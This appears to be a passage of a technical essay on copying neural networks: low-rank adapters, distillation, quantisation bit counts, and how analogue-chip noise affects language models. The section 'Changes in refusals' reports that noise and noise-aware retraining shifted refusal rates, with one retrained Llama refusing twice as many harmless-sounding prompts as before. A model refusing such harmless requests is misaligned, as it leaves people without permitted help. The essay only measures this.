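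For a large language model, retraining every weight would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the large weight matrix W fixed and adds a small trainable correction:

y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here A has only r rows and B only r columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and r is 16, the adapter has 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in W.

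*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) tested low-rank adapters on a simulated analogue version of Llama 3.1 8B. Hardware noise had reduced the model's accuracy on a reasoning task to 37.98%. Adapters with about 0.5% as many parameters as the model raised it to 70.74%, about 15 percentage points below the digital version's accuracy.

In that design the adapters run on digital processors. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, instead simulate adapters stored in analogue devices. A device with 100 steps between −1 and 1 cannot register a change smaller than 0.02, so four successive training updates of 0.005 would all be lost. The team therefore adds up small changes in digital memory and writes them to the device once they total a full step.

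With noisy inputs, Llama-3-8B then scored about 44 out of 100 on a question-answering test that measures overlap with correct answers. It scored 29 to 30 without the running total, and about 48 with noise-free inputs. The adapters learned both to answer the questions and to compensate for the hardware, so these scores don't show how closely the repaired model resembles the original.

An adapter this small cannot generally make a functional copy. If each of the million weights in W has its own independent error, the adapter's 32,000 numbers cannot cancel them all. Training the adapter corrects the errors that hurt the task most and leaves the others.

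### Learning by imitation

Someone copying a network can also ignore its weights and train a second network, called the student, on the outputs of the first, called the teacher. This method is known as distillation, and Hinton helped develop it.

A teacher's probabilities contain much more information than its final answer. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a network shown a dog gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "wolf" 0.06, "fox" 0.02 and "cat" 0.0001. The student learns to reproduce these numbers, and so learns that this dog looks more like a wolf than like a cat.

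To make small probabilities count for more, engineers calculate them at a higher "temperature" T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the z values are the teacher's raw scores. If these four animals are the only options, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the dog to about 0.71 and raises the wolf to 0.18, the fox to 0.11 and the cat to 0.007. Training then reduces the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

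*Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (Lyu, 2026) treats distillation as a route for theft, because it can replicate a model's behavior without access to its parameters or architecture. Distillation therefore works even when nobody understands the hardware that runs the original model, the teacher. But the student model learns only from the inputs it is given, so it may behave quite differently on others, and the teacher has to keep working until distillation is finished.

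Hinton calls this process slow and painful, but that describes human education better than machine learning, because machines can go through millions of examples without a break. Even for them, the process is much slower than copying a file.

### Laborious or impossible?

In *Hinton*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the gears to ascension (2023) accepts that a structural copy of such a chip would be inexact but argues that Hinton overestimates how much this matters. One could scan the chip, use a trained AI system to convert the scan into settings for new hardware, and then distil the original's behaviour into the copy. This might well give a better copy than distillation alone.

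Other forum commenters think copying is a laborious engineering problem that a small research field could solve. For example, engineers could build in connections for reading the signals between layers and match the copy to the original a few layers at a time. They could also distil the network once into a digital computer and make all further copies from that version.

The objectors are right that nothing here makes copying impossible in principle. A network can use a peculiarity of its hardware only if that peculiarity stays much the same from training to use, which gives engineers time to measure it. If a property changes too quickly or unpredictably for engineers to measure, the network cannot rely on its exact value either. The network could rely on the property's average or typical variation, but engineers can measure those too.

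Finding the interactions could still take an enormous amount of work. Thompson's 100 cells form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact. If only direct neighbours interact, there are 180 pairs to check, but the copyist must first establish that the other pairs don't. A network with billions of devices could have far more interactions than weights, and probing them might disturb the circuit. Even with complete measurements, the second device may be unable to reproduce the first one's behaviour, as with the interferometer that could not reach θ = 0.05.

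So I would reject the strong version of Hinton's claim, that imitation is the only way to pass on what such a device has learned. The weaker claim that copying w alone can fail, even when someone has read and written it perfectly, still holds. A backup of the weights from a device like A is therefore of limited use once A is destroyed, unless someone also recorded A's gains or its outputs while it still worked.

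### Other uses of the term

Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston use "mortal computation" more broadly in their 2023 paper of that name. They apply it to systems whose computing is tied to keeping themselves intact, as when an organism regulates its temperature and energy supply. Weights that suit only one device are a small part of this idea. A copy of all the weights would leave out the body that the system works to maintain.

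Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* applies the term to consciousness. It assumes that consciousness is a computation, a view called computational functionalism, and that some conscious beings, such as non-human animals, cannot run computer programs. By his definition, a system that performs an immortal computation must be able to perform the basic instructions that make up that computation. These beings cannot, so he concludes that consciousness must be a mortal computation and not a program. The step about basic instructions is doubtful, because a fixed circuit can add two numbers without being able to run the instructions of a program that adds them. Kleiner leaves open whether an immortal computation could realise a mortal one, in which case a digital computer might still be conscious.

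## How many bits does a trained weight need?

Anyone who copies a weight has to decide how many digits to keep. Most of the evidence on this comes from digital language models, because engineers have spent years rounding their weights to save memory. Rounding also makes a model faster, because the hardware has to read the weights from memory for each token the model produces.

### Rounding to four bits

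*A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes 4-bit weights as standard for running language models. It uses a common format in which each weight becomes an integer from −7 to 7 and a group of weights shares one scale. Here is the procedure for the weights 0.12, −0.52, 0.31 and 0.70:

1. Choose the scale. The largest weight should become 7, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.
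2. Divide each weight by the scale, which gives 1.2, −5.2, 3.1 and 7.0.
3. Round to the nearest integers: 1, −5, 3 and 7.
4. Store these integers in four bits each, along with the scale.
5. Multiply by the scale when the network runs. The weights come back as 0.1, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.7.

The errors are 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, with a typical size (the root of their average square) of 0.015.

One can estimate this error without knowing the weights. If neighbouring levels are Δ apart, rounding moves a weight by at most Δ/2 in either direction. Suppose that every error e in this range is equally likely. The average squared error is then

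(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12, with e running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2

so the typical error is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. For a step of 0.1 this is 0.029. The four weights above did better partly because the largest weight in a group always lands exactly on a level. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, notes that the formula is exact only for very fine steps but is still a good approximation at four bits. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, and therefore the error.

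### One large weight spoils the scale

Suppose the last weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70. The scale would rise to 1.0, and the four weights would be rounded to 0, −1, 0 and 7, so two of the three smaller weights would become zero. The typical error would be 0.29, about twenty times as large as before.

The rounding error relative to the weights depends on the ratio of the largest weight in the group to the typical one, which Jokar calls the crest factor. Each time this ratio doubles, the relative error doubles, which loses about one bit of precision (slightly less at four bits). In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a high ratio can leave nearly all the weights on a few levels of a plain 4-bit format, so that each 4-bit code carries as little as a sixth to a tenth of the information it has room for.

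Large values often matter a great deal to the output, so engineers use smaller groups rather than clipping these values, which would be easier. A large weight then makes the scale worse only for the other weights in its group, but the model has to store more scales. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" format really uses 4.25. A separate 16-bit scale for every four weights, as in the worked example, would double the storage.

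NVFP4, a format from the chip maker NVIDIA, puts weights in groups of 16. *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) describes an 8-bit scale for each group and one 32-bit scale for the whole table of weights. Including the scales, each weight takes about 4.5 bits. Its levels are unevenly spaced (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign), so small weights get finer steps than large ones.

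Another remedy is to rotate the weights before rounding them. Multiplying the list 0.12, −0.52, 0.31, 7.0 by a suitable 4 × 4 table of 0.5s and −0.5s, called a Hadamard matrix, gives 3.46, −3.03, −3.86, 3.67. This spreads the large value over all four numbers, so the scale falls from 1.0 to 0.55 and the typical error from 0.29 to 0.18. If the layer's inputs go through the same rotation, the two rotations cancel and the layer computes what it did before. Without rounding, the rotated network would be a functional copy of the original with entirely different weights.

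Jokar demonstrates the effect of rotation on sixteen weights, fifteen ordinary and one large. Rotation halved the crest factor, from 3.7 to 1.9, and cut the rounding error from about 14% of the typical weight to 8%. Rotation helps less when the levels are unevenly spaced, as in NVFP4, and can sometimes do harm.

### Letting one error cancel another

Rounding each weight to its nearest level gives the closest copy of the weights, but not always the closest copy of the layer's output. Suppose a unit has weights 0.14 and 0.33 and its two inputs are always equal. With a scale of 0.1, nearest rounding gives 0.1 and 0.3. For inputs of 1 and 1, the output falls from 0.47 to 0.40.

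GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the errors so far. Here it would round 0.14 down to 0.1 and add the missing 0.04 to the second weight, making it 0.37, which rounds to 0.4. The output is now 0.50, an error of 0.03 instead of 0.07, even though the second weight is now further from its original value. The method estimates which inputs tend to rise and fall together by running sample text through the network. If two inputs are unrelated, adjusting one weight cannot cancel an error in the other.

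GPTQ therefore makes the weights less accurate so that the copy behaves more like the original, at least on inputs that resemble the sample text. The benefit varies. *OSFP4* (2026) compares 4-bit versions of Google's Gemma-4-31B on eight benchmarks. When only the weights had four bits, nearest rounding kept 98.9% of the 16-bit model's average score and GPTQ kept 99.5%. When the layers' inputs also had four bits, GPTQ did slightly worse than nearest rounding, and the best method kept 99.96%.

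Differences this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another. On a set of 198 difficult science questions, one of the rounded models scored 78.8% and the original scored 77.3%, a difference of three questions.

### Training with the rounding in place

All of these methods round the weights after training, whereas quantisation-aware training rounds them during training. The training program keeps a precise version of each weight but uses the rounded version to calculate the network's output. It then calculates the change to each weight as if no rounding had taken place, and applies that change to the precise version.

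Updates too small to change a rounded weight add up in the precise version until their total is large enough to change it, as with the adapters stored in analogue devices. Training also adjusts all the weights to work with the rounded values. After training, the developers can discard the precise weights.

Which weights count as the original depends on how the model was trained and released. If a company trains a model in 16 bits and rounds it to 4 afterwards, the 4-bit version is an approximate copy. If it trains the model with 4-bit rounding and releases only the result, the 4-bit weights are the original, and copying them and their scales gives a bitwise copy.

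Rounding weights during training rather than after it matters most at very low precision. *pQuant* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects results for weights of less than two bits. Two methods that round after training kept 61% and 69% of the 16-bit model's accuracy, and fine-tuning with rounding kept up to 79%. BitNet, which Microsoft researchers trained with 1-bit weights from the start, kept 90%. These figures come from different models, and if the tests were multiple choice, as in the paper's own experiments, guessing accounts for a good part of the lower scores.

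### Three different bit counts

Common answers to how many bits a weight needs are about 11, about 3.6 and about 4, but these figures measure different things.

**Eleven bits for an exact copy.** A weight in the BF16 format takes up 16 bits, but not all of them carry information. The information in a set of symbols, called its entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is how often each symbol occurs. If four symbols occur with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. A Huffman code reaches this figure by giving them codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, whereas codes of equal length would need 2 bits each.

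Zhang and colleagues, whose lossless compression method appears in the first section, found that the 8-bit exponents of language model weights have an entropy of only about 2.6 bits. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. The sign and the seven mantissa bits are close to random, so they can hardly be compressed. Storing a weight losslessly therefore takes about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits. In practice, the method shrank Llama 3.1 405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, or 10.9 bits per weight.

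The exponent's figure should be low if the weights roughly follow a bell curve. The exponent gives a weight's size only to within a factor of two, so two exponents can cover the range from half a standard deviation to two standard deviations from the centre, which contains 57% of the curve. Over the whole curve, the exponent's entropy is about 2.5 bits. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive similar limits for a wider family of curves, which they expect weights to follow because of the way random training updates add up.

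Later work gives similar totals. Tan and colleagues put the entropy of BF16 weights at 11 to 12 bits, and their own code compresses weights in a range of formats to within 0.1 bits of the entropy. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) gives 10 to 12 bits. Shorter formats compress less. Yang and colleagues compressed language models with 8-bit weights by 10% to 15%, to about 7 bits per weight. Their theoretical limit of 4.67 bits allows only one bit for the mantissa, so it does not apply to copying existing BF16 weights exactly.

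These entropies depend only on how often each value occurs, not on any pattern in the order of the weights. For example, the random starting weights of an untrained network might also come to about 11 bits each, yet a short program can regenerate all of them from a single random seed. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for a trained network, other than repeating the training with the same data and exactly the same arithmetic.

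The memristor with 2,048 levels also stores 11 bits, but its levels are evenly spaced, like the equation solver's fixed-point numbers, so it records small weights much less precisely than BF16 does.

How much a network can memorise is a different question from how many bits its weights need. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because the sequences contain no patterns, a model can predict them only by memorising them.

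After training, the team calculated how many bits it would take to write down the data using the model's predictions. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised. As the data set grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters held 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra digits stored nothing.

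The figure is a lower bound, since a better training method might fit more in. It also depends on the task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar test with random labels gave about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge.

A file cannot hold more information than it has bits, so if a network has memorised 3.6 bits of random data per weight, a copy that stores only 2 bits per weight must have lost some of that data. Even 3.6 bits per weight may not be enough for a copy, because the memorised data are spread across all the digits of all the weights, mixed with digits left over from the random start of training, and no one knows how to separate them. A language model trained on ordinary text has also learned general patterns, which this experiment was designed to exclude.

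**Useful performance takes about four bits per weight.** This figure comes from rounding the weights of trained networks and testing the results. Rounding to 8 bits usually makes little difference. *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that rounding weights to the nearest 8-bit value changed each of nine benchmark scores by less than 2 points, and some rose. At 7 bits, one programming score fell by 4 points. Four bits often work too, as with Gemma-4-31B, but engineers then have to choose the scales and rounding more carefully.

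Even rounding to 8 bits can lower a model's scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights whose average score fell from 48.8% to 44.3%, though in that test the inputs to each layer and the model's working memory of the text so far were also rounded.

Four bits per weight are often enough for a network about as capable as the original. This is a lower standard than any of the four senses of "copy", because two networks with equal scores can make different mistakes.

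### What developers release

Four-bit weights are now common in the models that companies release and in versions that users make themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss models store most of their weights in MXFP4, a format similar to NVFP4. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as another leading model with low-precision weights. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes quantisation-aware training for two versions of Google's open models. One has 4-bit weights in blocks, and the other, for phones, mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights.

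According to Jokar, the large 4-bit mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026, which run only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, do not use rotations. Their developers give each group of weights its own scale, keep the most sensitive tables of weights at higher precision and, in some cases, apply the rounding during training.

Developers have also begun to do the arithmetic of training in 4-bit formats, the subject of *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) and *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026). This is meant to speed up training, whereas quantisation-aware training makes the finished model smaller but usually makes training slower.

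### Is there a floor at four bits?

Ogilvy argues in *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) that real information is lost below roughly 3.5 to 4 bits per value. He points out that Apple compressed a language model for its devices to an average of 3.7 bits per weight and matched the uncompressed version. An earlier study by Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer found that 4 bits gave the best trade-off between size and accuracy. At the search company Algolia, where Ogilvy works, quality dropped quickly when engineers stored the numbers that represent documents in fewer than 3 to 4 bits each. Those numbers are not weights, so this result supports the claim only by analogy.

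Yet Ogilvy's own networks average about 1.8 bits per weight. Training determines whether each group of 64 weights uses 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits. In one network, 69% of the groups ended up with 1 bit and only 3.5% with 8, so the average hides large differences between weights. A network with 131 million of these weights predicted the text of simple stories slightly better than a 16-bit network with 55 million, and took up 29 megabytes instead of 109.

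Ogilvy reconciles this with his floor by arguing that the total information stays about the same and is spread over more weights. His figures fit this idea quite well. The larger network has 131 million weights at 1.82 bits each, which makes 238 million bits, or 4.3 for each weight of the smaller network. In a second comparison, a network with 1.46 billion weights matched a 16-bit network with 593 million while using 3.7 times less storage, which again comes to 4.3 bits per weight of the smaller network. The close agreement may be partly luck, since there are only two comparisons and Ogilvy chose the sizes.

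Maskey and colleagues go further and find that 1-bit weights are the best use of a fixed amount of memory. They trained three models whose weights fill about 7.8 gigabytes each, two of them with the rounding in place. To describe how much a weight is worth at precision P, they fit the formula

effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the number of weights and γ is about 3.3 for their best format. Under this formula, a weight of 4.25 bits is worth 0.72 of a full-precision weight, and a weight of 1.25 bits is worth 0.31. The table applies it to the three models and shows their scores on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

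| Weights | Bits per weight, with scales | Effective weights | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16 | 4.0 billion | 33.2 | 27.9 | 12.8 |
| 12 billion | 4.25 | 8.7 billion | 50.9 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| 31 billion | 1.25 | 9.7 billion | 51.6 | 45.3 | 18.3 |

Both low-precision models easily beat the 16-bit one, but the 1-bit and 4-bit models are much closer to each other. The formula can't settle which of those two is better, because it makes the effective weights per bit of memory rise as P falls, whatever the value of γ, so fewer bits always come out ahead. The benchmark scores are better evidence, but all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the largest took roughly eight times as much computation as the smallest. The comparison is therefore fair when the limit is memory for running a model, but less fair when it is the training budget.

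Zhang, Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic about 1-bit weights. In their experiments, 1-bit models gained less from growing larger than 16-bit models did. They suspect this is because a few weights in an ordinary network matter far more than the rest, whereas all weights in a 1-bit network matter about equally. When they kept 4% to 5% of the weights at 8 bits, a network with 700 million weights, averaging about 1.3 bits each, matched a purely 1-bit network with 1.3 billion. Their 1-bit weights share one scale across a whole table, while those of Maskey and colleagues have a separate scale for every 64 weights. Separate scales let some groups of weights have more influence than others, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

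Scales may also explain why an earlier study by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that the best precision was about 6 bits. Maskey and colleagues point out that studies reporting heavy losses at low precision often did not use block scales or unevenly spaced levels.

### The case for 1.58 bits

A weight that can be −1, 0 or 1 carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Zhang (2026) argues in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* that this is the lowest workable precision. He proves that large enough networks with more than one bit per weight can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, and that 1-bit networks cannot.

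However, the proof for 1-bit networks assumes that every weight is 0 or 1. Without negative weights, a network cannot subtract. In a stack of ReLU layers, for instance, raising an input could never lower the output. Practical 1-bit networks use weights of −1 and 1, so they can subtract. They can also imitate a weight of zero by giving two copies of the same unit weights of −1 and 1, so that their contributions cancel. A ternary network can therefore be rebuilt from −1s and 1s by using more units, and the theorem does not rule out 1-bit weights of this kind.

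The positive half of the result is little help in estimating how much memory and computation a network needs, because the network may have to be extremely deep. Ternary weights may still be a better choice than binary ones, depending on how much accuracy they give for their size, which only experiments can determine.

### Why a copyist cannot use the 1-bit results

Most of the disagreement comes from holding different quantities fixed. All the researchers cited here find that very low precision makes a network worse if the number of weights stays the same, and Ogilvy says so about his own method. If total memory is fixed instead, the saved bits can be used for more weights, and training can adapt those weights to low precision.

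Someone copying an existing network cannot choose the number of weights or change how they were trained. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, using Llama models of 1 to 70 billion weights rounded to 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits after training. Accuracy rose steadily with the total number of bits. The models' confidence was the best guide to correctness in models of moderate size rounded to 4 bits. A 4-bit version's confidence can thus be more useful than the original's, but this difference also makes it a less faithful copy.

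Under the formula of Maskey and colleagues, a 4-billion-weight model at 1.25 bits would be equivalent to one with only 1.25 billion full-precision weights, even if it had been trained with the rounding. Rounding a model that far after training would probably do more damage. A copyist could instead train a larger 1-bit network to imitate the original's outputs, but this distillation would produce new weights, not a shorter record of the old ones.

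## How much random error in the weights can a network bear?

Rounding a weight gives the same error every time, so methods such as GPTQ can adjust neighbouring weights to compensate. The errors in an analogue copy are harder to deal with because programming noise differs from chip to chip and from one write to the next, and read noise differs from one reading to the next. Engineers cannot cancel these errors in advance, so they try to make the network less sensitive to errors in general.

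With simulated noise modelled on a real chip, the three language models discussed below lost between 2 and 10 percentage points of average accuracy. Their weights were typically off by a few per cent of the largest weight. Errors that follow a bell curve have no maximum size, so a copy with such errors has a typical error σ but no guaranteed tolerance. Most of the tests measure only whether the copy does its tasks as well as the original, which is less than a behavioural copy requires.

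### From the weights to the output of a layer

A unit calculates y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … If each weight has an independent error eᵢ, the output is off by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … The squares of independent errors add, so if every eᵢ has standard deviation σ, the typical error of the output is

σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

For the inputs 3 and 1 from the first section, ‖x‖ is √10, or about 3.2. Errors of 0.01 in the weights therefore change each unit's output by about 0.03.

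With 1,000 inputs of size 1, ‖x‖ is about 32 and the same weight errors change the output by 0.32, but the output is usually larger too. If the weights have a typical size s and their signs are unrelated to the inputs, the typical output is s‖x‖, so the relative error is σ/s however wide the layer is. A unit whose weights match the input pattern has a smaller relative error, because its output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the error grows only with the square root of that number.

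The noise therefore has to be small compared with a typical weight, but on a chip the noise depends on the largest weight, which sets the scale for the others. If the largest weight in a column is four times a typical one, noise equal to 2% of the largest weight is 8% of a typical weight, and the output is off by about 8%.

The formula is exact for one layer with correct inputs and independent errors of equal size. Errors with a common cause, such as a change in temperature, add up instead of partly cancelling. Later layers also receive inputs that are already wrong. If 30 layers each added an independent 8% error and passed earlier errors on at their original size, the total would reach 44%. Real networks magnify some errors and suppress others, so we can't use this calculation to predict how much worse the network will perform its task.

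### Curvature

For that, one can look at the training loss L. If the weights w change by small errors e, then

L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + g·e + ½eᵀHe

Here g lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the middle term disappears. The last term is half the sum of all the products Hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ. If the errors are independent and average zero, the products of two different errors also average zero, while each eᵢ² averages σ². This leaves

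expected rise in loss ≈ ½σ² tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, one for each weight.

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss is 50*a*² + 0.5*b*². The second derivatives are 100 and 1, so the trace is 101, and random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight raises the loss by about 0.5 on average. Nearly all of this rise comes from *a*. If an engineer writes the value of *a* ten times as precisely, the rise falls to 0.01, but doing the same for *b* alone would barely change it.

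The approximation fails when the noise is large enough that the curvature of the loss changes over the range of the noise. It can also fail for a single chip if the network is not at a minimum of the loss, because the slope term averages to zero over many chips but may raise or lower the loss on any one of them.

The trace also depends on which weights are used to represent a given function. Rescaling a ReLU unit, as in the first section, leaves the function unchanged but can make one of the unit's weights far more sensitive to error. Rescaling is not an easy way to reduce the effect of analogue noise, because a chip's noise grows in proportion to the weights.

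### Training with noise

Hardware-aware training is based on adding fresh random noise to the weights at every training step. This favours regions where the loss stays low at nearby weights, which usually means that the Hessian of the loss has a small trace.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how random noise in the weights affects ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, using small pictures from 100 categories. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent at each noise level. Noise is given relative to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that feed one output).

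| Noise in training | Tested without noise | Tested at 2% | Tested at 5% | Tested at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| 5% | 78.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| 8% | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

The ordinary network lost 2 points of accuracy at 2% noise and 23 points at 5%. Under the curvature formula, the increase in loss should be about six times as large at 5% as at 2%, but the drop in accuracy was about eleven times as large. This is only a rough check, because accuracy and loss are different measures.

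At each noise level, the best network had trained with more noise than it later faced. Jacobson and colleagues explain that matching the two levels works best on the training pictures, but extra noise in training works better on new ones. The benefit is clear at 7% noise, but at 2% it is about a hundredth of a point, far less than the variation between runs.

Another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest and trains the network from there. It gave higher accuracy than training with random noise when the test noise was small (79.1% against 77.7% at 2% noise), but lower accuracy when the test noise was large (53.6% against 61.4% at 7% noise). The best training method therefore depends on the chip. In simulations of one type of flash memory, the ordinary network lost no accuracy. On a simulated resistive memory, its accuracy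 fell to 65.6%, and training with random noise raised this to about 74%.

### Language models on a noisy chip

Most earlier work on hardware-aware training used small networks. Büchel and colleagues applied it to two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion weights, and the 1-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They simulated the noise from measurements of IBM's 64-core phase-change chip, using two devices for each weight. As a percentage of the largest weight, its standard deviation is

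σ = 2.11 + 0.245w − 0.00306w² + 0.0000123w³

where w is the size of the weight, also as a percentage of the largest. This gives 2.1% for a weight of zero and 8.3% for the largest weight. A weight a quarter as large as the largest gets 6.5%, which is about 26% of its own value.

To make the models more robust, the team retrained them as follows:

1. The original model generates 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of the amount used to train it.
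2. At each step, the training program adds new random noise to the weights, with a standard deviation of 2% of the largest weight in each column (3% for Llama).
3. The program compares the noisy model's next-token probabilities with the original's and applies the correction to the noise-free weights.
4. It clips any weight that lies too far from zero, typically at about three standard deviations.

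The program also simulates the chip's 8-bit converters. Retraining Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors.

The third step, distillation, made a large difference. In a smaller experiment on public text, a model trained to match the original's probabilities averaged 67.0%, while one trained only to predict the text averaged 58.9%.

The table shows results for Phi-3-mini on nine benchmarks and, separately, on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The noisy scores are averages over ten random draws, each representing a different chip.

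| Version of Phi-3-mini | Average, no noise | Average, noise | GSM8K, no noise | GSM8K, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 70.0 | 62.0 | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| Retrained for noise | 68.4 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| 4-bit, trained with rounding | 65.7 | 60.6 | 69.9 | 60.1 |
| 4-bit SpinQuant, fixed input ranges | 63.3 | 28.7 | 68.5 | 2.9 |
| 4-bit SpinQuant, adjustable input ranges | 67.6 | 43.7 | 74.8 | 17.0 |

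With noise, Llama's average score fell from 45.5 to 35.7. Retraining raised the noisy score to 40.9, recovering about half of the loss. The original model's GSM8K score also varied much more between random draws of the noise, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points compared with 1.0 for the retrained model. Two chips programmed with the same original weights could therefore differ considerably in how well they do mathematics.

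SpinQuant, which rotates the weights and then rounds them with GPTQ, did worst under noise. With fixed input ranges, its average score was about the same as guessing. The reason is not obvious, because rotation usually shrinks the largest weights, which should reduce the noise. With simpler noise, equally large for every weight in a column, the SpinQuant version of Llama held up slightly better than the original. At the least, a model that still works after rounding may not work under noise.

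Büchel and colleagues also tested higher noise levels. In these runs, the original model lost 7.1 points of accuracy at the normal level, 19.9 at one and a half times that level and 36.4 at twice. If the drop in accuracy grew with σ², as the curvature formula suggests, the last two figures would be 16.0 and 28.4. The retrained model lost 2.3, 5.5 and 10.6 points, much closer to the 5.2 and 9.3 that a square law gives. One would expect this if retraining had found a flatter region, where the approximation holds for larger errors.

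After a simulated year of drift, the original model's score on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 84.6% to 58.9%, and the retrained model's had still fallen to 68.6%.

### Why clipping helped more than noise

In an experiment with 10 billion training tokens, retraining with clipping but no added noise raised Phi-3-mini's noisy average from 62.9 to 65.4. Adding noise during training as well raised it to 66.0. Clipping thus appears to have contributed 2.5 points and noise only 0.6, though the 2.5 points also include any benefit from the retraining itself.

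Clipping works because the noise is proportional to the largest weight. If the noise is 2% of the largest weight, limiting that weight to 3 instead of 8 lowers the noise from 0.16 to 0.06. Across Phi-3-mini's layers, clipping raised the average signal-to-noise ratio from 12.0 to 13.7 decibels, so the noise shrank by about 17% relative to the weights.

A separate test supports this explanation. The team divided the weights into blocks of 512 × 512, each with its own scale. This raised the original model's average under noise by 1.8 points, only about a quarter of the points lost to noise. The retrained model's average did not improve, because clipping had already removed the large weights that made separate scales useful.

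Phi-3-mini did best when trained with 2% noise, although the simulated chip's noise was above 2% for every weight. Training with more noise did not help, which is the opposite of what Jacobson and colleagues found for their image network. One possible reason is that they trained their network with noise throughout, whereas Büchel and colleagues had to preserve the abilities of a model that was already trained. Clipping had also provided much of the robustness to noise.

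### Changes in refusals

Noise can change a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. Büchel and colleagues gave the models 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They used GPT-4 to classify whether the answers were refusals.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, no noise | With noise | Harmless prompts refused, no noise | With noise |
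|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 82.0% | 73.3% | 18.4% | 11.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | 81.5% | 80.7% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Llama, original | 77.0% | 79.1% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama, retrained | 88.5% | 87.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

Noise made Phi-3-mini refuse fewer prompts of every kind and made Llama refuse slightly more. The rate at which the original models refused harmful prompts also varied by 7 to 9 percentage points between random draws of the noise, so an engineer would have to test each chip to know how often its model refused them.

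Noise hardly changed the retrained models, but retraining itself had changed Llama. Before any noise was added, the retrained Llama refused twice as many harmless prompts as the original. A network that tolerates errors better can therefore be a less faithful copy.

### Why equal errors can do unequal harm

A 4-bit format with levels from −7 to 7 has steps of one-seventh (14.3%) of the largest weight. The typical rounding error is this step divided by √12, or 4.1% of the largest weight. That is somewhat more than the 2% to 3% noise used in training and within the range of the chip's noise.

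Rounding the weights to 4 bits and noise from the chip did similar harm to the retrained Phi-3-mini, whose average score was 66.6 with rounding and 66.2 with chip noise. In models prepared only for rounding, chip noise did much more harm than rounding.

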